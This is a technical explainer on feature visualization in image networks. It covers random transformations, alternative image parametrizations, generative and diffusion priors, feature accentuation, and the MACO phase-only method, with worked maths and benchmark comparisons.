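Suppose a unit computes a plain weighted sum, $L(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ at every step. If the software first shifts the image by $s$ pixels, the gradient becomes $w$ shifted back by $s$ pixels. The average over all shifts from $-m$ to $m$ is a blurred copy of $w$. For a wave with a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel along the direction of the shift, the blur multiplies its strength by

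$$b(f) = \frac{1}{2m+1}\sum_{s=-m}^{m} e^{2\pi i f s} = \frac{\sin\big((2m+1)\pi f\big)}{(2m+1)\sin(\pi f)}$$

Shifts of up to 8 pixels in either direction give 17 possibilities. The finest wave has a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel, so it changes sign with every pixel of shift. The nine even shifts contribute +1 each and the eight odd ones contribute −1 each, so averaging over all the shifts leaves 1/17 of the wave. A wave with a period of 224 pixels keeps about 99 per cent of its amplitude.

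| Wave repeats every | Strength left, shifts up to 8 | Strength left, shifts up to 8 and then up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 99% | 99% |
| 64 pixels | 89% | 86% |
| 32 pixels | 60% | 52% |
| 12 pixels | −22% | −7% |
| 4 pixels | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 2 pixels | 5.9% | 0.7% |

The minus sign means the average gradient pushes the image toward stripes with light and dark swapped. A second shift, as in Lucent's default, makes this side effect much weaker. For a checkerboard, which alternates in both directions, the factors multiply, and a single shift of up to 8 pixels each way leaves 1/289 of the gradient.

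A shift of up to 2 pixels leaves only a fifth of the finest wave, which fits the observation in *Feature Visualization* that even a small amount of transformation seems very effective.

When Adam optimizes wave coefficients, it removes any fixed factor that a blur applies to the gradient, just as it removes the frequency scale. It does not remove the effect of jitter, which changes the sign of each step's gradient but not its size. In the example, the finest wave's gradient averages 1/17 of its full strength but has a typical size of 1, so Adam's steps for that wave go back and forth and mostly cancel each other out.

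### Why a real network behaves differently

The linear unit responds to a fixed part of the image, whereas a channel applies its filter at every position. Without strides, pooling and image borders, shifting the image would not change the channel's mean activation, so jitter would have no effect.

Jitter removes the part of the response that depends on where the image falls on the network's sampling grid. GoogLeNet reduces a 224-pixel image to 14 × 14 positions at mixed4a, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Shifting the image by 16 pixels moves the activations over by one position and otherwise leaves them nearly unchanged, but a smaller shift changes which pixels land on the sampling points. Strides put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, and these stay fixed relative to the network while the image moves. Shifts from −8 to 8 pixels cover just over one full spacing, which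 is enough to even the patterns out.

When jitter shifts the image, the gradient for a genuine feature mostly shifts with it, so it adds up from step to step, including at sharp edges that a blur would weaken. Noise that excites the channel at any position adds up in the same way, so jitter can't remove it.

The linear example fits a single neuron much better, particularly in the first layer, where the neuron computes a weighted sum before its nonlinear step. If the image's norm is limited, the best image for such a neuron is a picture of its filter, and adding jitter makes that picture blurred. A deeper neuron isn't linear, but a large shift can still move the pattern out of the region the neuron responds to.

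*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) optimized images for the neuron at the centre of each channel and found that images made with strong jitter did not reliably activate it. The study therefore used no jitter in the early blocks of the network, up to 4 pixels in the next blocks and up to 16 in the rest. This made the images somewhat less legible but the activation values more accurate.

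### Scaling, rotation and the border

Scaling and rotation move different parts of the image by different amounts. A rotation by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels, and a scale factor of 1.05 moves it by 5 pixels. These operations therefore disrupt fine textures that depend on exact spacing or alignment with the pixel grid, even those that would have survived a shift of the whole image. Neither operation moves points near the centre much, so robustness there depends mostly on jitter. Because the first shift comes before the scaling and rotation, the pixel at the centre also changes from step to step.

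Both operations need new pixel values at points between the old pixels. With linear interpolation, a point halfway between a black pixel and a white one becomes grey, and the finest wave vanishes there. The sampling points fall at different offsets from the old pixels across the image, so that wave keeps about half its contrast on average. ryanholbrook's port copies the nearest pixel instead, so it lacks this smoothing.

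A shift also leaves an empty strip along one side of the image. If the software filled it with black, the network's input would contain a hard edge that isn't part of the optimized image, and the optimizer could build a pattern around it. *Feature Visualization* describes padding as a way to prevent such edge artifacts. Lucent's default fills the margin with mid-grey, which is almost the colour of the starting image, so the edge is hardly visible at first. It becomes visible as the image gains contrast, but its position keeps changing.

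The margin can also keep the outermost pixels in view. Without it, a shift of up to 8 pixels would push the outermost column out of the frame in 8 cases out of 17, and pixels outside the frame get no gradient. Lucent's list avoids most of this problem because it has no final crop. The 2017 recipe does crop, which restores the original size, but the border pixels then miss some steps.

Users who write their own list of transformations should check how it pads the image. According to Lucent's reference documentation, `pad(16)` with no other settings mirrors the image at its edges, while the default list pads with grey. Mirroring avoids a sudden jump in colour, but a pixel near the border appears twice and receives gradient from both copies, which may favour symmetrical patterns there.

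### Units that the transformations misrepresent

The expected objective favors whatever survives the transformations, even when the unit is selective about angle, size or fine detail. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* counts transformations among the faithful methods because, unlike a generative model, they depend only on the network under study. They add no knowledge of photographs, but someone still has to choose how far to rotate the image, and that choice can change the picture.

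If a unit responds only to lines within 10 degrees of vertical, the transformations in the 2017 recipe never rotate a vertical line out of that range. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), which studies how someone could alter a network so that its visualizations mislead, uses much stronger transformations for some of its images. They include two separate random rotations of up to 20 degrees each, which together tilt the line by more than 10 degrees in 56 per cent of steps. An image with lines at several angles can then score better on average, and a researcher could mistake the unit for a detector of curves or starbursts.

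The transformations can also bias pattern size. The same list scales the image by a factor of 0.75 to 1.05, then takes a crop covering half to three quarters of its area and enlarges it to 224 pixels. After both steps, the network receives a pattern about 14 per cent larger, on average, than the one in the saved image. If the unit responds most strongly to a particular size, the saved pattern will tend to be smaller than that size. ryanholbrook's port has a milder version of this bias because its scale factor is never below 1. Lucent's default factors are symmetric around 1 and should cause little such bias.

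Interpolation weakens very fine texture before the image reaches the network. When a unit responds to such texture, the optimizer may therefore produce a coarser pattern that activates the unit less. A researcher who suspects this can repeat the run with jitter alone, because shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation.

### How strong to make them

The objective value helps only a little in choosing the strength of the transformations. Channel 476 in Lucid's tutorial reached 2420 without transformations. Single runs gave 1853 with a shift of up to 2 pixels and 1196 with the strong list, slightly more than the 1151 with the supposedly weaker default. These values are also not directly comparable, because the software records the activation of the transformed copy, not of the finished image. A fairer comparison would run each finished image through the network without transformations.

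*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* reports a rule of thumb that deeper models need more transformations, and stronger ones. The sampling grid offers one possible reason. By mixed5a, the positions in GoogLeNet are 32 pixels apart, twice as far as at mixed4a, and it takes the article's shift of up to 16 pixels to cover that distance. The settings for ResNet18 follow the same pattern from layer to layer, although the reason there was to keep the centre neuron active. The rule has a limit, since the same paper finds that the approach fails on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. (Its own method, MACO, makes do with two: added noise and random crops.)

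*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) tested strength more directly, on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It compared no transformations with three levels:

| Level | Shift | Rotation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

Level 1 was best or tied for best on five of the six ordinary channels tested. The sample is small, and because each level changes all three settings at once, the result can't show which setting matters.

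One feature in the same study showed the opposite effect. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits a layer's activations into features meant to be easier to interpret. With weak transformations or none, the feature's image looked like a muddy crowd. Strong transformations produced a clear structure of cables, which matched the dataset examples. Mild transformations are therefore a sensible default, but it is worth making a second image with strong ones and comparing both with photographs that activate the unit. If the two images differ, the unit may respond to more than one thing, or one of the settings may have hidden what it responds to.

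Published comparisons between methods need similar care. *VITAL* (2025) proposes a method that matches the network's activations on the optimized image to those on real photographs, and it still applies jitter at every step. For its "Fourier" baseline, it cites *Feature Visualization* (2017) but uses MACO's noise and crops instead of the transformations listed in that article. The baseline's scores therefore apply to the Fourier parametrization with different transformations, and the full 2017 method might have scored better or worse.

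## Other parametrizations: shared images, coordinate networks, transparency, 3D textures and generators

The Fourier parametrization can produce almost any image that pixels can, and its main benefit is an easier search. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists other reasons to change what the optimizer adjusts. A parametrization can make some kinds of solution more likely than others, or rule out unwanted images. It can also let a researcher optimize something that isn't an image, such as the paint on a 3D model.

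### Shared images

To make a row of five images that shifts from one channel to another, Lucid gives the first channel weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the second channel the reverse. But each image starts from its own random noise, so an eye may appear at the top left of one image and at the bottom right of the next. These differences in layout obscure the subtler ones that come from the objective.

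Olah's remedy was to build each image from a part of its own and a part that all the images share:

$$P^i = \sigma\left(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the images and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid that keeps colour values between 0 and 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution.

A toy problem from the article shows why this aligns the images. Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, stand for two images, and each is optimized to minimize $L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$. This function has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1, so the pair has four solutions, and $x$ and $y$ agree in two of them. The slope is $L'(z) = 4z(z^2-1)$, so gradient descent with small steps takes any positive number to 1 and any negative number to −1. If $x$ and $y$ start at random, they end up at different minima half the time.

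Now write $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, and let the optimizer adjust $u$, $v$ and the shared number $s$. Both slopes act on $s$, so for a small step size $\varepsilon$ the changes are

$$\Delta x = -\varepsilon\left(2L'(x) + L'(y)\right) \qquad \Delta y = -\varepsilon\left(L'(x) + 2L'(y)\right)$$

Suppose $x$ starts at 0.6 and $y$ at −0.1, where the slopes are −1.54 and 0.40. Without sharing, $y$ would fall to −1. With sharing, its initial rate of change is proportional to $1.54 - 2 \times 0.40 = 0.74$, so it rises through zero, and both numbers end at 1. Solutions with opposite signs still exist, but fewer starting points lead to them. Sharing acts as a preconditioner that makes whatever $x$ and $y$ have in common change three times as fast as their difference. It also makes them more likely to start with the same sign, which happens two times out of three if $u$, $v$ and $s$ come from the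 same normal distribution.

For images 128 pixels on a side, Lucid's example adds six shared layers to each image's own Fourier part. These layers range from 8 to 64 pixels on a side, and Lucid enlarges them to full size. The shared layers can then hold large landmarks such as eyes, while each image keeps its own detail. Sharing doesn't limit which images are possible, because each image's own part could produce any image alone. Lucent's `alignment` objective instead changes what the optimizer maximizes. The article's final animation combines a shared parametrization with a penalty of this kind.

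### Coordinate networks

A compositional pattern producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that takes a position $(x, y)$ and returns a colour $(r, g, b)$. Running it at every point of a grid gives an image. The optimizer adjusts the CPPN's weights using gradients backpropagated from the unit to the pixels and then through the CPPN.

Lucid's CPPN has 8,451 parameters, about an eighteenth of the 150,528 values in the 224×224 image it produces. It therefore cannot produce most images, and noise is especially hard. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same coordinates, so a small network built from smooth functions gives them almost the same colour. Lucid's CPPN examples use no penalty and no random transformations.

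Each weight in a CPPN affects the whole picture, so broad patterns appear first and fine details later. Deeper CPPNs produce finer detail. The image has no fixed resolution. Lucid optimizes a CPPN at 224 pixels and then draws it at 800 by computing colours at more closely spaced points. This gives smoother curves but no new information about the unit.

CPPN images resemble paintings made with coloured beams of light. Very different channels produce this look, so it comes from the CPPN, and glowing curved bands in an image are not evidence that the unit responds to them. The article presents CPPNs mostly as a tool for art, but researchers could also use them to check images made another way. A shape that appears in both a CPPN image and a Fourier image is less likely to be an artifact of either parametrization.

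### Transparency

When a researcher visualizes a single neuron, the optimizer fills the whole frame, and the picture doesn't show which areas matter. Mordvintsev's solution was to add a fourth number to each pixel, its opacity or alpha, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). The network accepts only three colours, so the software first lays the image $I$ over a background $B$:

$$O_{rgb} = I_{rgb}\, I_a + B_{rgb}\,(1 - I_a)$$

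With a fixed black background, a transparent pixel would just be another way to make a black one. The software therefore draws a new random background at every step. The article uses smooth random noise, because photographs and other kinds of noise made no meaningful difference. The optimizer can't rely on a background that keeps changing, so it would make the image opaque everywhere. To prevent this, the objective $L$ gets an extra factor:

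$$L_{\text{new}} = L \times \left(1 - \operatorname{mean}(I_a)\right)$$

The factor makes opacity more expensive as the image fills up. At an average opacity of 0.5, raising the average by 0.01 costs 2 per cent of the objective. At 0.9, it costs 10 per cent. A region is worth making opaque only if it raises the activation by more than that. (This assumes a positive activation. If $L$ is negative, the factor rewards opacity instead.)

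Almost anything could thus fill a transparent area without much effect on the unit. The area may still have some effect, because the factor also removes regions whose contribution is too small for their size. MACO obtains its transparency map with less computation, from gradients that the optimization already computes.

### Textures on 3D objects

A 3D model consists of a mesh of triangles and a texture, the flat image that covers the mesh. Each corner of a triangle has coordinates $(u, v)$ for its matching point on the texture. Optimizing a flat image in the usual way and wrapping it around the model would leave visible seams where the texture's patches meet. The patterns would also point in random directions and vary in size across the surface.

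Lucid instead optimizes the texture through pictures of the finished object:

1. Start from a random texture in the Fourier parametrization.
2. Place a camera at a random position, aimed at the centre of the object, and render a picture.
3. Run the picture through the network and backpropagate from the unit to the picture's pixels.
4. Pass each pixel's gradient on to the point of the texture that gave the pixel its colour, update the texture, and return to step 2.

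Each view provides a gradient only for the surfaces it shows, so the camera has to keep moving. The changing views also work like strong random transformations, since a pattern must activate the unit from many angles. The mesh never changes. Athalye and colleagues had used random views in a similar way to make physical objects that fool classifiers.

The method yields seamless textures with consistently oriented patterns. These textures are harder to interpret as evidence about a unit than flat images are, because the researcher chose the object and its outline may contribute to the activation.

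### Style transfer with Fourier images

Style transfer uses the same loop with a different objective, which has two parts. One part compares the optimized image's activations with those of a content photograph, position by position. The other compares its Gram matrices, the same measure that the diversity term uses, with those of a style picture.

Fourier images made style transfer work on GoogLeNet, a network other than VGG. Lucid's developers also used random transformations, but these alone don't explain the success. When the developers switched back to pixels and kept the transformations, the optimizer had much more trouble reaching a good result. When they turned the transformations off as well, checkerboard patterns were visible. GoogLeNet's good results are also evidence against the theory that VGG has an advantage because newer networks reduce the resolution more aggressively and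 so lose information about position.

The developers also applied styles to 3D models. Because the optimizer handles one view at a time, it optimized each view to contain every element of the style, so using Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the style produced stars everywhere. They fixed this by comparing the style picture's Gram matrices with a running average of those from recent views.

### Generators

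A CPPN restricts the image by a simple rule. A learned prior does so with a model that researchers have trained on photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $y$, the code, into a realistic image. They kept its weights fixed and optimized the code:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \left(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\right)$$

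where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of unit $h$ in the network under study and $\lambda = 0.005$.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. The generator's input, called a code, is a set of activations from one CaffeNet layer. Its output had to match the photograph's pixels, produce similar activations in a classifier, and fool a discriminator. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from layer fc6, where each number depends on the whole image, gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code between 0 and three standard deviations, based on its values for real photographs. This improved the images substantially.

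The results looked far more like photographs than earlier visualizations did. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

### What came from the generator

*Feature Visualization* calls learned priors the most photorealistic approach, but warns that it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network and which from the prior. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. An image of loose fur may activate it as much as an image of a whole dog. If the generator has learned to produce whole dogs, the result will be a dog, and a researcher may conclude that the unit detects dogs. The researcher can't detect this mistake from the picture and its activation, because the legs and background don't lower the activation.

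Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this objection. They trained three copies of CaffeNet on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. For the first copy, they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They did not change the generator. The images generated for units trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for units trained on ordinary photographs often showed whole objects in natural colours.

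So the generator can produce images unlike normal photographs when a unit responds to them. But the experiment doesn't resolve the concern about units like the fur detector, which don't respond to overall structure. It tested units that were likely to respond to structure, because a network has to learn how the parts of an object fit together to tell an ordinary photograph from a shuffled one.

In a more relevant experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes, including "tabby cat" and "school bus", for which the method had produced patches of texture instead of whole objects. They found that only 2 to 18 per cent of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view. When they moved those photographs into new classes and retrained the network, the images for the new classes showed whole buses and standing cats. The generator evidently doesn't add a complete object to every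 image, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But researchers still can't tell from this result which details of a particular image to trust.

This generator also produced poor human and animal faces, so a unit that detects faces could appear to detect something else. Image quality was highest for CaffeNet and fell for GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the generator works better for networks similar to the one it learned from, though greater depth might also weaken the gradient. Either way, less clear images from the ResNet don't show that its units have learned less clear features.

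### Diffusion models

Recent methods replace the generator with a diffusion model. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion fixed and optimizes a text prompt so that the generated images activate chosen units of a classifier. DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues, optimizes the vectors that represent the words, so its prompts need not consist of real words.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can't express everything a unit may respond to, such as a fine texture without a name. Their method, EnergyDPS, therefore uses no text. If $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, the method aims to draw images from

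$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

If two images are equally probable under $p$ and one activates the unit by 1 more, then with $\beta = 2$ that image becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and shifts the noisy image along the gradient. This procedure produces a range of plausible images that activate the unit, whereas an optimizer searches for a single best image.

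Looking at images across a range of activation levels can reveal content that is missing from those with the highest activation. For one feature of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, images with moderate activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, while images with high activation showed a tennis ball.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made which images. Their individual scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer (the averages in the paper's main table differ slightly). The raters disagreed a great deal about MACO. One gave it 2.77, close to the 2.90 for EnergyDPS, and another gave it 1.02. The MACO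 baseline is also doubtful, because the paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that optimizes pixels, whereas MACO optimizes phases. If the description matches the code, the comparison provides little evidence about MACO.

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while steering the images more and more strongly towards a description of a great white shark, and the images changed drastically. They concluded that adding a second goal to the objective can change what the images show when the aim is to study the feature itself, though they consider such goals appropriate for explaining how a network handles a particular task. The result also means that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally, and the diffusion model supplies any part of the picture that nobody specifies.

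To test how much the prior matters, they replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They accept that explanations depend on the chosen prior, but show that stronger guidance moves the images steadily away from what the diffusion model produces unguided, so the unit does have an influence. A more direct test would be to compare how people describe a feature when they see images made with different priors.

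The problem differs when the diffusion model is itself the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* optimizes the compressed representation, or latent, that a diffusion model works on, so that one of the model's own features responds strongly. The optimization starts from an image the model produced while the researchers artificially boosted that feature. This method doesn't need a second model trained on other photographs, but the starting image already suggests what the feature represents, and some of that image may remain after optimization.

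### Starting from a photograph

A photograph can also provide natural structure, and unlike a generator's contribution, it is known exactly. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerate whatever activates a unit in it. If $x_z$ is the image made from Fourier coefficients $z$, they look for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; f_v(\tau(x_z)) - \lambda \left\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x_z)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \right\rVert$$

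Here $f_v$ is the unit's activation, $f_\ell$ gives all the activations of an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop, usually with some added noise. The second term keeps the new image close to the photograph. The software applies the same $\tau$ to both images and averages the result over 16 random draws per step. New objects appear all over the picture when $\lambda = 0$, as in DeepDream, and nothing visible changes when $\lambda$ is very large.

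The distance is measured in an early layer because pixel distance tolerates faint patterns. If two plain grey images differ by $d$ at each of $N$ pixels, they are $d\sqrt{N}$ apart, but an image with equal stripes of the two greys is only $d\sqrt{N/2}$ from each. Adding the stripes is therefore a smaller change in pixel distance than slightly brightening the whole image, although a person notices the stripes sooner. Early layers detect edges, so they respond strongly to the stripes. In the experiments, a pixel penalty left faint patterns in the background, while the layer penalty concentrated the changes on the relevant objects.

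The parametrization mattered here too. Optimizing Fourier coefficients gave meaningful changes, while optimizing pixels directly gave adversarial noise. MACO also worked, but its images were slightly noisier and had less contrast, probably because keeping the photograph's own Fourier magnitudes constrains the image too much.

Accentuation adds an explanation of one particular response. For example, GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. An ordinary visualization of the truck class could not have shown the curtain's role.

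The method can also produce a false explanation by adding features that the photograph did not contain. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although "school bus" was among the classes that the iguana suppressed most. A photograph that already activates the unit as strongly as possible will not change. Hamblin and colleagues therefore show the changes only where a separate attribution method finds that the original photograph activates the unit. They set the threshold for this mask from many photographs, so that an image without the feature can be fully masked. Their library, Faccent, extends Lucent.

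To check whether the network processes accentuated images normally, Hamblin and colleagues made 1,751 of them from 50 classes and compared their activations with those of photographs of the same class. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs than the photographs did with each other, while ordinary feature visualizations correlated much less. Part of this result follows from the method, because the penalty keeps early activations close to those of a photograph. Exaggerating the features that images of a class share may also make an image more typical than most real examples.

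They also tested 298 people on 50 GoogLeNet units. For each unit, they chose a photograph that activated it strongly but differed from its top dataset example. Participants then judged which of two similar images would activate the unit. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with an accentuated image, 55.9 per cent with the top dataset example and 50.3 per cent with no explanation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The advantage over dataset examples was statistically significant ($p = 0.021$) but small, even though the test used cases for which dataset examples were likely to be poor guides. Participants scored best with accentuation on 22 units, with no explanation on 17 and with dataset examples on 14, counting ties in each total.

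## MACO: optimizing phase while fixing magnitude

The Fourier parametrization makes low frequencies grow faster at first, but it doesn't limit the magnitude of any frequency. If adding fine detail keeps increasing the objective, the high frequencies eventually catch up. Fel, Boissin and colleagues measured this effect in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, made ten images for each of its 1,000 class logits, and averaged the magnitude of each frequency over all the images. On average, the optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training photographs.

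They did not find this excess in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks, and suggest that boosting the low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep. The measurement doesn't show that depth is the cause, because a ViT also differs from VGG in its patches and attention layers. Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), doesn't depend on the cause. It fixes the strength of every wave at a natural value and lets the optimizer change only the phases.

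### Phase as the only variable

Each wave's complex coefficient has a polar form, $z = re^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. MACO sets $r$ to the average magnitude over a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of photographs, such as ImageNet, and looks for the best phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big] \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

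Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The software computes $r$ once and can reuse it for any unit. The optimizer adjusts half as many numbers, 75,936 instead of 151,872 for the 224-pixel image counted earlier. It also needs no penalty weight $\lambda$ or frequency scale.

A row of four pixels is enough to show what the phases can do. Let the constant wave have magnitude 4, the wave that repeats once along the row magnitude 2, and the wave that alternates from pixel to pixel magnitude 1. The inverse transform divides by 4, so pixel $n$, counted from 0, has the value

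$$x_n = 1 + \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{2} + \varphi\right) + \frac{(-1)^n}{4}$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase of the middle wave. (The other two can only keep or flip their sign, because pixel values are real numbers.) With $\varphi = 0$, the row is (2.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75), which is brightest at the left end. With $\varphi = \pi/2$, it becomes (1.25, −0.25, 1.25, 1.75), which is brightest at the right end. The squared values add up to 6.25 in both cases. They always will, because the sum depends only on the magnitudes:

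$$\frac{4^2 + 2\cdot 2^2 + 1^2}{4} = 6.25$$

Because MACO fixes the magnitude, the optimizer can move light and dark areas around but can't change the overall contrast or the balance of coarse and fine structure. MACO starts from random phases at full natural magnitude, which look like high-contrast clouds, whereas Lucid starts from an almost plain grey square.

Broad waves still change faster than fine ones, much as in the Fourier parametrization. An optimizer like Adam turns every phase by about the same angle, and the resulting change in the image is proportional to the magnitude $r$, which is larger for broad waves. But changing a wave's phase only shifts its position, so no number of steps can make it stronger.

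Fel and colleagues cite research on human vision to justify optimizing phase. When an image combines the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, people generally recognize the second. The evidence may be less uniform than they suggest, since one of the five studies they cite, by Guyader and colleagues, is titled *Image phase or amplitude? Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process*. Magnitudes may help people recognize the general type of a scene, even if phases matter more for recognizing objects.

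### One run, step by step

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random phase between −π and π for each wave.
2. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and apply the inverse Fourier transform to get an image.
3. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every value, cut out a random crop that averages 25 per cent of the image, and resize it for the network.
4. Run the crop through the network and backpropagate from the unit to the image, then to the phases.
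5. Add the absolute values of the image gradient to a running map, update the phases, and return to step 2.

Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps of NAdam, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum, at a learning rate of 1.0. The first step therefore turns each phase by about one radian, or 57 degrees.

The crops suppress fine noise independently of the fixed magnitudes. The paper's images were 512 pixels on a side. If "25 per cent" refers to the side length, a crop is 128 pixels wide, and a network that takes 224 pixels receives it enlarged 1.75 times. The finest wave in the image, which repeats every 2 pixels, then repeats every 3.5 pixels in the network's input. So the image can't supply a pattern that alternates from one input pixel to the next, the kind of pattern with which strided convolutions cause the most trouble.

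Crop sizes differ between implementations, which alone can make two MACO images of the same unit differ. Xplique, from the DEEL research project, uses 32 crops per step by default and shrinks them from 50 to 5 per cent of the image over the run, according to its documentation page *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*. The optimizer therefore arranges large shapes first and small details later. Horama keeps the crops between 20 and 25 per cent throughout.

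The MACO formula also doesn't specify how to keep pixel values in range or how to handle colour. The second row of pixels in the example contains a value of −0.25. If the network expects values from 0 to 1, software has to bring this value into range, which can change the magnitudes. Replacing −0.25 with 0 changes them from (4, 2, 1) to (4.25, 1.75, 0.75), and a sigmoid would also alter them. The formula covers only a single grid of numbers, so an implementation must decide how to handle colour. If it optimizes decorrelated colour axes and then mixes them into red, green and blue, the magnitudes in the red channel depend on the relative phases of the three axes. If the range adjustment or colour mixing happens after the inverse transform, the finished image has natural magnitudes only approximately.

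### The transparency map

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's total energy, so areas that don't affect the unit fill up with cloudy textures and fragments instead of staying grey. This makes it harder to see which parts of the image matter. MACO therefore comes with a transparency map, which fades out the areas that had little influence during optimization.

The map costs almost nothing to compute. To obtain the gradient with respect to the phases, backpropagation has to pass through the gradient with respect to the pixels:

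$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

The software stores the first factor at every step and averages its absolute values at the end. The resulting map has no effect on the optimization, unlike the opacity values in Lucid's transparent images. SmoothGrad, a method for explaining individual predictions, similarly averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph.

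A large gradient at a point shows that a small change there would have changed the activation, but not necessarily that the finished pattern there contributes to it. The map also includes gradients from early steps, when the image was still mostly random. If all crops lie inside the image, pixels near the border appear in fewer of them, so the map will tend to have higher values near the centre unless the software corrects for this.

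### Scores on three networks

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct pixel optimization on three networks: a standard ViT, FlexiViT (a ViT that accepts different patch sizes) and ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network. For each network, they made 500 images per method, each optimized to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class. The two older methods used ten transformations from Lucid, while MACO used its noise and crops. They left out methods with a learned prior, since a generator trained on photographs would score well on realism regardless of what the unit detected.

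The plausibility score measures how far an image is from the nearest photograph of its class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the whole set of images with photographs of the same classes. Lower scores are better for both.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
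| Plausibility | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |

The third score, transferability, is how often each of six other classifiers, all convolutional networks, recognized the intended class in the images. The table gives the percentages, with one row for each network and method.

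| Images made for, and with | MobileNet | VGG16 | Xception | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt (small version) | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT, MACO | 68 | 64 | 85 | 88 | 96 | 84 |
| FlexiViT, Fourier | 38 | 30 | 61 | 25 | 52 | 32 |
| ViT, MACO | 48 | 50 | 73 | 63 | 84 | 66 |
| ViT, Fourier | 37 | 30 | 62 | 25 | 55 | 31 |
| ResNetV2, MACO | 93 | 90 | 97 | 82 | 93 | 93 |
| ResNetV2, Fourier | 36 | 20 | 64 | 21 | 60 | 25 |

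MACO has the best scores in every comparison, but the margins vary widely. On ResNetV2, its FID is less than 2 per cent better than Fourier's, but other classifiers recognize its images 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38 per cent for Fourier's. This second measure, transferability, is more convincing because the other two scores improve as images get closer to ImageNet photographs, and MACO takes its magnitudes from such photographs.

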